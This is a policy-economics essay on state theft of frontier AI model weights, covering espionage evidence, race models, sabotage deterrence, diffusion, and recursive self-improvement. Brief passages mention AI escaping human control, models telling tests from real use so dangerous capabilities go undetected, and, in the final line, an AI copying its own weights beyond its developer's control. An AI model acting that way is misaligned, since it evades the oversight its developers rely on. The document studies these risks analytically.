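In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) estimate the loss to American victims. They collected 164 publicly known cases of attempted economic espionage against US companies, of which 126 succeeded. China was the beneficiary in about four-fifths of them. They compared the publicly traded victims with other firms in the same industries.

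Revenue at companies that lost secrets fell by about 40% within five years, relative to the other firms. Spending on research and development fell by a similar amount, although more gradually, and that estimate is less certain. Companies where attempted thefts failed showed no such decline, which suggests that theft caused the damage. But there were only 38 failed attempts. Companies with poor security may also be badly run in other ways, although Kao and Tadepalli found no significant differences between the two groups before the attempts.

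In Katz and Shapiro's model, a leader invests less because it expects others to copy it. The fall in research spending fits that prediction, but the companies Kao and Tadepalli studied may simply have had less money to spend after losing sales. If fear of theft were the main reason, other firms in the same industry should also have become more cautious. Kao and Tadepalli found no meaningful effect on those firms, although some may not have known about the theft.

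The victims changed little about how they managed their research. They did not reduce their work with foreign inventors, hiring of Chinese graduates in technical subjects or business in China. Kao and Tadepalli find this lack of reaction puzzling. It is a warning for AI policy that developers may respond to the risk of theft more slowly than the models assume, even after a theft.

The losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that a stolen technology matters less where new ones soon replace it, although they acknowledge other explanations. Research spending fell only in less concentrated industries. In concentrated ones, the victims were usually leading firms and apparently still earned enough to continue their research. Frontier AI changes quickly and has few leading developers, so a theft might reduce a developer's research by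 less than the 40% average.

Thieves may also gain less than their victims lose. In the ten years after a successful theft, American exports in the affected industries fell by about 40% and world exports by about 10%, while China's share of the market did not rise detectably. The industry figures are less certain than those for individual companies, partly because Chinese exports also grew in industries where the theft had failed. They also cover only cases that became public. A state that kept a stolen model for its intelligence service might gain a great deal that trade statistics would not show.

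## Whether better security slows or speeds a race between states

Besides lost sales and research spending, governments care about which country will first build AI far more capable than today's. Researchers usually describe the goal of this race as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Either might let its owner overpower other countries. It might also escape human control, so a country that neglects safety in its hurry puts everyone at risk. If protecting the weights made countries hurry more, it could do harm even while preventing theft.

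### The two arguments

A country that is six months ahead can spend up to six months testing a model, improving its safeguards or negotiating with its rival, and still be the first to use it. If the rival steals the weights, the leader loses that time. Better security might therefore slow a race, because a leader that can count on keeping its lead has less need to hurry. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes the related argument that restrictions on hardware and better protection of research methods would let a leader pause for longer before a rival overtook it.

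The opposite argument is that better security speeds up the race by making winning worth more and losing worse. If the loser can soon steal the winner's weights, the winner will not be the only country with the model for long, so both countries have less reason to hurry. In the leak game described earlier, better security doubled the gain from being first.

A larger prize speeds up a race only if the countries in it have chips or engineers they aren't already using. Theft can also speed up a race by itself, because it helps the follower catch up. In Grossman and Shapiro's model of a two-stage race, both firms work harder once that happens.

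Both arguments can be right at once. In the illustrative case, the rival state would have an equal model of its own six months after the developer releases one, and each month with the model is worth $200 million to the state. If a crash programme costing $300 million shortened the wait to four months, the two months gained would be worth $400 million, or $100 million more than the programme cost. The programme would also make theft less valuable, because stolen weights would give the state the model three months before its own was ready instead of five.

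| Illustrative case | State's gain from theft alone, $ million | From the crash programme alone | From both | Developer's average lead if the state takes its best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security | +550 | +100 | +410 | 3 months |
| Strong security | +50 | +100 | +70 | 4 months |
| State-resistant security | −50 | +100 | +10 | 4 months |

Under ordinary security, the state relies on theft. It has a 60% chance of getting the model one month after release and otherwise waits six months, so the developer's lead averages three months. Under strong security, a crash programme becomes the state's better option. Its own research speeds up, as the second argument predicts, but the developer's lead is four months, one month longer than under ordinary security. If the state could not speed up its research, the lead would average five months under strong security and six under state-resistant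 security.

A more effective crash programme, costing $700 million and cutting the wait to two months, would reverse the result. The state would still prefer theft under ordinary security and the programme under strong security, so better security would shorten the average lead from three months to two.

The argument that better security slows a race assumes that the follower can't speed up much. A shortage of chips limits how much China can speed up, but its government could direct more of the country's chips to a single project. The argument also depends on how the leader uses a longer lead. If having secure weights makes a government value being first more highly, it may use the lead to get even further ahead.

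### Whether a lead is worth racing for

People who want their country to race usually assume that AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would give this advantage. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A follower that can steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres can keep the gap small.

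They model the argument as a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. They then lower the payoff from both countries racing, because hurried development makes war and loss of control more likely. They also lower the payoff from racing alone, partly because of theft and sabotage.

| What the two countries do | Payoff in the case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After adding doubts about the winner's advantage |
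|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the one that races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| One holds back alone | 0 for the one that holds back | 0 | 0 |

In the first two versions, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this is no longer true in the third. But racing is still never worse than holding back in that version, because its payoff is the same (3) if the rival holds back and higher (1 instead of 0) if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Their conclusion also requires that a country's restraint makes its rival's restraint more likely, a claim they defend separately. They also warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

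If theft reduced the payoff from racing alone to 2, a country would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival at least 50% likely to do the same. If better security raised that payoff back to 3, the country would need to be certain that its rival would hold back, and at 4 even certainty would not be enough. So if racing is pointless because a lead can be stolen, better security could make racing worthwhile again. This does not mean that developers should leave their weights unprotected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it among the problems that better alignment research cannot solve.

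*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that trying to win the race in secret is dangerous for a country even if the secrecy holds. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If China can spy on an American project, it can steal the research or the weights and keep pace. If it can't, it may attack the project before it succeeds, because losing the race would leave China at America's mercy.

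They consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might conceal its progress, but its electricity use, construction, chip purchases and researchers' movements would probably reveal the project. Or China might expect to win and see no need to attack, but that would require a very close race in which neither side had time for safety.

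The first half of the dilemma is weaker if the thief lacks the chips to keep pace with the next model. The second half can hold even if security is imperfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 by being left behind and 60 by launching an attack that prevents this. It attacks if its chance of being left behind is more than 60%. If it has a 60% chance of stealing the weights, its chance of being left behind is only 40%, so it does not attack. If better security lowers the chance of theft to 20%, its chance of being left behind rises to 80%, so it attacks.

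Strict security can also make a project easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that it tends to concentrate the project in fewer places, which a rival could destroy in a single strike. The draft standard for RAND's level 5 might have this effect because it confines each weight enclave to one facility.

A government would attack only if it thought war was less dangerous than losing the race. Both sides have nuclear weapons, so an attacker would have to believe that it could keep the fighting limited. Nobody can test that belief in advance, but Katzke and Futerman think a government might hold it, especially about a cyberattack or a strike with conventional weapons.

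### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the major powers deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. It suggests this threat could keep the peace, and calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares attack because the other could destroy it in return.

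The threats would follow an agreed scale. The first step is spying, and the second is covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights, damaging training runs and causing chips to fail. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the scale clear in advance so that a rival does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary.

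The proposal works only if countries cannot protect their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. An enemy could also sabotage the site during construction. They compare this shared weakness to the one preserved by the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that neither could feel safe enough to strike first.

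They therefore recommend less security than RAND's highest levels, enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release the weights on principle, but not the most capable states. Trying to stop those states, they argue, would take years, drive away foreign researchers and increase the risk of escalation. They consider public release a greater danger than theft by a superpower, because terrorists could use a released model.

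On RAND's scale, this advice corresponds roughly to level 3, which would leave the illustrative state able to steal the weights. It may also be hard to keep weights from terrorists if states can steal them, because each state that steals a model becomes another place from which criminals or a disillusioned employee could take it. Letting a superpower steal the weights could therefore raise the chance of the public release that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to prevent.

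Sabotage would also be a less reliable deterrent if developers improved their security for other reasons. A network without outside connections keeps out hackers who want to damage a training run as well as those who want to copy the weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model in a hidden data centre might then start a war. They add that states have rarely managed to do severe, targeted damage by hacking, even during wars.

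Deterrence also requires each government to believe that its rival would carry out the threat. Both sides know roughly what a nuclear attack would do, but AI keeps changing, and governments may disagree about which project is dangerous enough to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to distinguish such projects from ordinary commercial services, but the inspections would need the cooperation of the country under suspicion.

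Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any standoff to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers train advanced models without large data centres. They also worry that governments would train AI to seek power over their rivals, which might make the AI harder to control. Still, they think deterrence deserves further study because an unrestrained race could also lead to war, and they do not claim to know whether deterrence or such a race is riskier.

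### How much time security could buy

Gan puts numbers on the claim that security buys time. In the model, a follower advances both by its own research and by learning from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month. A follower learns quickly when it is far behind, but has less left to learn as it catches up. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed a, a gap of G takes

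T = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

months to close. A follower with no diffusion would need G / a months.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind, and diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month (δ). Diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the gap is 100 points when the leader stops, the follower closes about 11 points through diffusion and 2 through its own research in the first month. When the gap is down to 50 points, diffusion closes only about 5 a month. The follower would take almost 16 months to catch up at a constant research speed, but it takes 12 in the full model because its research speeds up as its computing power and its AI improve.

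Nobody has measured these quantities. Gan takes the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates the 81% from them. In the constant-speed version, a 12-month catch-up time would imply a diffusion share of 94% if the follower were four months behind and 58% if it were eight months behind.

The scenario also assumes that a country developing AI at full speed would take 18 months to get from a model that automates software work on AI to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe along the way. A country that pauses can continue its safety research, which makes later development less dangerous. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in either country if the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead.

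| Gan's scenario | Longest pause by the leader, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 0 | 80% |
| Leader pauses | 12.0 | 29% |
| Leader pauses, follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| Leader pauses, diffusion is half as fast | 15.2 | 18% |

Halving diffusion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 11 percentage points, but about 7 of those points come from the longer pause. If the leader still paused for only 12 months, the chance would fall to 25%. These figures don't measure the effect of better security if the leader never pauses.

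They also assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country reaches the goal, for example because that country can then protect the world from the other's AI. If the follower's danger instead continued until it reached the goal itself, a 12-month pause by the leader would do much less good, lowering the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

Gan keeps the follower's effort fixed, so the model does not test whether better security would make the follower race harder. It can still be used to estimate how much harder the follower would have to work to cancel the benefit. With Gan's inputs, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The follower could bring it back to about 12 by doing 50% more research of its own. That would take about 2.3 times as much computing power, since Gan assumes that doubling research speed takes four times as much.

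A stronger reaction would leave the leader with less time than it had before. In another calculation, meant to represent countries with more equal computing power, Gan halves diffusion and raises the follower's own research enough to keep its starting speed the same. The follower then catches up in 7.6 months, because its own research does not slow as the gap closes. Raising its research that much would take about ten times as much computing power for research, so chip controls strengthen the case for security by making it harder for a follower to replace what it can no longer learn from the leader.

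Gan models diffusion as a steady flow of methods, which fits leaked research ideas better than stolen weights. A successful theft would close most of the gap at once. If the chance of theft were 20%, a leader that planned to pause for 12 months would lose its lead early one time in five, even if its methods leaked slowly.

### What countries know about each other

Security measures that protect the weights also tend to hide a developer's progress from rival countries. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this model, competition and knowing too much about a rival's progress both make disaster more likely.

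Suppose each of two countries can skip up to six months of safety work, and each month the winner skips adds five percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the countries know they are level, each may skip all six months to get ahead, and the chance of disaster is 30%. If they know one is seven months ahead, the leader can do all the work and still win, and the chance is zero. If both situations are equally likely, the average chance is 15%.

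Now suppose neither country knows which situation it is in. Each might do all the safety work, because skipping it would often not change who wins, and the chance of disaster would be zero. Or each might skip it all in case the race is close, and the chance would be 30%. A larger prize makes skipping it more likely. Secrecy can therefore reduce the danger when countries have only moderate reasons to race and increase it when they are desperate to win. In a 2024 model, Emery-Xu and co-authors examine such choices between countries. Gan describes the model's central question as how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive winning is.

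Roussel and colleagues study the size of the winner's advantage directly, in a preprint that has not undergone peer review. In their model, two countries choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for both countries. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does equally well. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

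A simplified version shows why W matters. Suppose the countries are equal, a pause removes the risk, and a country that races alone is certain to win. If both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that breaks the pause can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is at least as good if

C ≥ W / 0.3 − 1.

A catastrophe must be at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good when W is 1, but only 1.3 times as bad when W is 0.7. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where a smaller winner's advantage leaves more room for a stable pause by both countries.

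Theft reduces the winner's advantage, W. If stolen weights would make the loser equal to the winner, a 60% chance of theft lowers W from 1 to 0.4, and both countries would keep to a pause if a catastrophe were at least a third as bad as winning is good. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 20%, W rises to 0.8, and both would keep to the pause only if a catastrophe were at least 1.7 times as bad as winning is good. This supports the argument that security encourages racing.

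In the full model, however, better security can also slow the race. Countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and a country with a large lead can pause with less fear of losing. If security keeps the follower from catching up, it makes winning more valuable but also preserves the lead that allows the leader to be careful. The follower may still race while the leader pauses, so a secure lead is more likely to make one country cautious than both.

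Even if both countries would rather stop, each has to find out whether the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that earn more by improving their technology but risk a disaster that would end all profits. They note that the model may also apply to countries. A firm continues if another month of development would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance that the month brings disaster. If the month would raise profits by 2% but carries a 3% chance of disaster, the firm would rather stop, provided the other firm stops too.

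If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where further development would not be worth the risk if its rival had stopped. If the firms find out late, they may go further. If they find out very late, both may continue until disaster strikes, because neither expects that stopping would lead the other to stop in time.

Faster news about a rival does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each suspect the other will never stop. With little trust, both continue until disaster. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make early stopping impossible to sustain, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Further improvement makes early stopping sustainable again.

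Spying is one way for a state to learn that a rival has stopped work, so security that keeps spies out can delay that discovery. An agreement to stop would have to rely on inspectors instead. Gan considers a pause by both countries, during which inspectors would check data centres while the stock of chips kept growing. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, but less than six if it did so after two years. With assumed values for the benefits and the cost of monitoring, both countries would find the agreement worthwhile for about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring cost half as much.

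Inspection can expose secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to examine a site's code and report only whether the site is breaking the rules, an approach they describe as speculative but increasingly plausible. Counting chips exposes much less than examining code, but it can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

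## Where these models fail for AI

Most economists who model imitation assume a product sold for profit, such as a drug or a machine. A rival that copies it takes some of the sales, and everyone can see that it has done so. Stolen weights fit these assumptions poorly, and some of the differences are large enough to reverse the state's decision in the illustrative case.

### A stolen model can help build the next one

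A stolen model, unlike a copied drug, can speed up the thief's own research, so a calculation that counts only the months of use understates V.

In the illustrative case, suppose the stolen model lets the state finish its next model three months sooner. At $200 million a month, the time saved is worth $600 million, which raises V from $1,000 million to $1,600 million. State-resistant security, which gives a theft a 10% chance of success at a cost of $150 million, no longer deters the state:

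0.1 × $1,600 million − $150 million = +$10 million.

The earlier formula for V needs only one more factor to allow for this. The state has the stolen model for L − d months (the lead minus the time the theft takes) before it would have had an equal one anyway. If its research goes g times as fast during those months, it gains (g − 1) × (L − d) months on its next model. Adding these to the months of use gives

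V = a × s × (L − d) × g,

where a is still the monthly advantage with unlimited chips and s the share of the desired use that the state's chips can serve. The formula assumes that a month gained on the next model is worth as much as a month with the stolen one. With five months of use, saving three months requires g to be 1.6. State-resistant security still deters the state if g is below 1.5.

Most of the evidence on g comes from developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that handing development work to AI is speeding up the company, though no model can yet design and build its own successor. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this work AI does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than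 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from brief instructions while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or worked more independently, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to assess its own work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even an accurate rating would not give a value for g, because Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up research much if the slowest step is waiting for chips to run an experiment.

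An outside check has not settled the matter. Anthropic gave the research organisation METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remain very uncertain about it.

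Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to judge how strong the feedback is. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or chips. In their model, it does so if

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given quality. The proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is e, and c is the number of points a developer gains when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at 6.5. Progress would therefore keep accelerating on its own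 if each extra point raised research effort by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of model improvement now raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold claim very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably below 9%.

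At 9%, the product r × e × c is about 0.6. A lasting improvement of one point leads to a further 0.6 of a point, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last, and no fixed sum could represent the value of the weights.

Stealing a model for research can be worthwhile even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the frontier. If each point raises engineers' productivity by 9%, a thief that far behind would double its engineers' productivity by stealing the leading model. But research also needs chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of training models. If labour contributes a third of research effort, doubling its productivity makes research about 26% faster.

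| Illustrative case (state-resistant security) | Research speed (g) | Months saved on next model | V, $ million | Net expected gain, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help with research | 1.00 | 0 | 1,000 | −50 |
| Engineers twice as productive, chips unchanged | 1.26 | 1.3 | 1,260 | −24 |
| Three months saved | 1.60 | 3 | 1,600 | +10 |
| All research twice as fast | 2.00 | 5 | 2,000 | +50 |

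On current evidence, the second row is more plausible than the third, so state-resistant security would probably still deter this state, though that may change. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the benefit per point is rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In one comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

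Cunningham and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. AI may soon exhaust the easy improvements, or research may stall for lack of good data or chips for experiments. Progress might also be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Some evidence suggests that new algorithms work best in very large training runs. If so, a country that stole weights but was short of chips would gain less from discovering such algorithms.

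Theft could also affect the pace of the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that sharing improvements between organisations can make their collective progress self-amplifying even when no organisation's progress would be on its own. Suppose a one-point improvement at either of two developers leads to a further 0.6 points there and, through sharing, 0.5 points at the other. Each round of improvements is then 1.1 times as large as the last. But theft carries improvements only from the leader to the thief. If the leader learns nothing in return, its rounds of improvements still shrink, and eventually the thief's do too. The field would accelerate in this way only if the thief's own discoveries reached the leader, for example through published papers or open-weight models.

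### An accident could harm the thief too

In the usual models of imitation, copying benefits the thief and harms the victim. A sufficiently dangerous AI model could harm both, for instance by escaping human control. Theft might increase this danger, because the thief would run the AI model without the developer's monitoring and perhaps without the original safeguards. A thief that recognises this has less reason to steal than imitation models predict.

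Suppose that running the stolen model would give the illustrative state a 10% chance of an accident costing it $5,000 million. The expected loss is $500 million, which halves V to $500 million. Strong security, with its 20% chance of success, then deters the state:

0.2 × $500 million − $150 million = −$50 million.

The risk of an accident deters a state from stealing the weights only if the state believes in that risk. If it puts the chance of an accident below 5%, it still tries to steal them. A government might make such a low estimate because it trusts its own engineers, or because it suspects foreign developers of exaggerating the danger to discourage competitors.

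The state should also deduct only the danger the theft adds. If half of the 10% risk came from the developer's own use of the model, that half would exist whether or not the state had a copy. V would then fall only to $750 million, and the state would break even.

Economic models of shared danger differ on how much danger a second holder adds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger depends only on the more capable of two firms' models. A copy of the leader's model then adds no danger, and the state has no accident risk to deduct from V. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe can start at any developer. When each developer has a fixed hazard of its own, adding developers raises the total risk in the cases calculated, even if each one slows down. Gan's model seems closer to theft, since two holders can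 make separate mistakes.

Both papers also examine whether a shared danger would lead developers to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, two firms choose how fast to improve their models while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the better model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but racing is no longer a stable outcome when it is high, because a firm would do better by slowing down. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

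For two firms that are level, keeping pace with safety research pays at least as well as racing if

hazard of racing ≥ (1 − relative speed of safety research) × profit growth from racing.

If racing would increase both firms' profits by 4% a month, and safety research moves half as fast as AI development at full speed, the hazard has to be at least 2% a month. It may have to be higher, because each firm may still be tempted to pull ahead of the other.

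Gan applies the scenario described earlier, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, to three developers competing for a commercial prize. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. The developers race partly because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others, and partly because each wants to win the prize. Removing the contest for the prize before the ignored danger closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. Gan also reverses the order and averages the two results, which attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, so they do not measure how dangerous present development is.

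Gan finds that developers would slow to the same pace as under the common limit if they all published their discoveries immediately. None of them could then get ahead, and each would face all the danger that its own research created. This supports the argument that weak security slows a race, but theft is a poor substitute for publication because it may fail, takes time, and usually benefits only one side.

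The research benefit and the accident risk can offset each other. The table applies both to the released model.

| Illustrative case, $ million | V | Net gain against strong security | Net gain against state-resistant security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | +50 | −50 |
| Three months saved on the next model | 1,600 | +170 | +10 |
| 10% chance of a $5,000 million accident | 500 | −50 | −100 |
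| Both | 1,100 | +70 | −40 |

The state makes the same decisions with both adjustments as with neither. Both adjustments still matter, because governments may disagree about each of them. A state that expects a large research benefit and dismisses the danger is the hardest to deter and the most likely to use the stolen model carelessly.

### Hidden models and undetected thefts

In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms know when a rival has innovated, and in Reinganum's, everyone learns immediately that somebody has succeeded. In AI, both sides may be unsure who is ahead, because AI models can be kept unreleased or copied secretly.

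*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that outsiders learn about the automation of AI research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Developers can misjudge their own models too. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer that underestimates its model will also underestimate its value to a thief, and may spend too little on security.

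Uncertainty can also discourage the thief. Suppose the illustrative state knows that the developer has an unreleased model but not how good it is. It considers the weights equally likely to be worth $2,000 million or $400 million, an average of $1,200 million. State-resistant security deters the state, which would expect to lose $30 million by attempting the theft. If a spy could tell the state the true value, it would attempt the theft only if the weights were worth $2,000 million, and would then expect to gain $50 million. The chance of that value is 50%, so the spy's information is worth up to $25 million to the state.

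The developer can therefore gain some protection by hiding how good its model is. Under strong security, however, secrecy isn't enough, because the average value already justifies an attempted theft, with an expected gain of $90 million.

Hiding progress also makes it harder for developers to slow down together. Late news about a rival can have the same effect in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model. In the newer model, the longer progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, so firms are more tempted to break an informal understanding to hold back.

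An undetected theft changes what the thief does but gives the victim no reason to change course. A leader that knows nothing of the theft would not work harder, as it does in Grossman and Shapiro's race, and might rely on a lead it no longer has. Suppose the state has made one attempt against strong security, and the developer would notice 40% of successful thefts. If the developer notices nothing, the chance that the state has the weights is still

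(0.2 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) = 13%.

A developer that planned to use a six-month lead for extra safety tests would face a 13% chance that the state already had the same model.

Models that assume copying is visible overstate how much a single theft affects the victim's research effort, and they understate the danger of depending on a lead. Secret copies can also distort estimates of V, the state's gain from a theft. If a state is already using a stolen model, published comparisons will make it look further behind than it is, so outsiders will overestimate what it would gain from another theft.

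Economists can allow for all this by using probabilities in place of known facts, as the calculation above does. But the answer depends heavily on the share of thefts that victims notice, which nobody knows. If the developer noticed 90% of successful thefts, the 13% chance would fall to about 2%.

### Motives without a price

The decision rule expresses every gain and loss in dollars, which suits a firm better than a state. The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise care only about profits.

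A government may want a rival's model because it fears what the rival will do with it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if AI progress accelerated, a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power. A state that expects this may value a copy of the model at far more than the money it could earn or save by using it.

A dollar figure can still be useful as a test rather than an estimate. State-resistant security deters the illustrative state unless the weights are worth more than $1,500 million to that state. The released model is worth $1,000 million in ordinary use, so fear or military ambition would have to add more than $500 million for theft to be worth attempting.

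Suppose the government sees a 5% chance that the rival could use its lead to dictate terms in a crisis, and believes that a copy of the model would remove this danger. The government will attempt the theft if it would pay more than $10 billion to avoid such a defeat, because 5% of $10 billion is $500 million. For a large country, $10 billion is a small price for avoiding military defeat. Even a modest fear could therefore lead a government to overcome security that looks sufficient on commercial grounds.

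Some governments might try to steal model weights however low their chance of success, as long as they had hackers to spare. Better security would still stop some of their attempts, but it would not deter them. This changes the case for the $400 million upgrade from strong to state-resistant security.

| Illustrative figures | State that weighs costs and gains | State that always makes one attempt |
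|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft under strong security | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of theft under state-resistant security | 0% | 10% |
| Saving to the developer from the upgrade | $160 million | $80 million |
| Saving to society from the upgrade | $1,000 million | $500 million |

The upgrade is still worth buying for society, but its net benefit is only $100 million instead of $600 million. The developer would recover just a fifth of the cost, so a government would have to contribute more to persuade the developer to go ahead. A determined opponent can make the upgrade more valuable, even though the upgrade deters nobody. If the state made up to three attempts and the weights kept their value, the upgrade would lower the chance of theft from 49% to 27% and save society almost $1.1 billion.

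Motives that have no price can also keep a state from stealing a model. A government may fear that the victim will mistake an intrusion for preparation for war, or may not want to endanger talks that matter more to it than one model. Either concern could deter a theft that the decision rule predicts. An outside analyst usually can't tell which motive is stronger, so a developer would be unwise to treat a negative expected gain as proof that it is safe.

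All of these models also assume that the thief is an outsider. But a sufficiently capable AI model might copy its own weights to computers beyond its developer's control, and fines and sanctions would not deter it.
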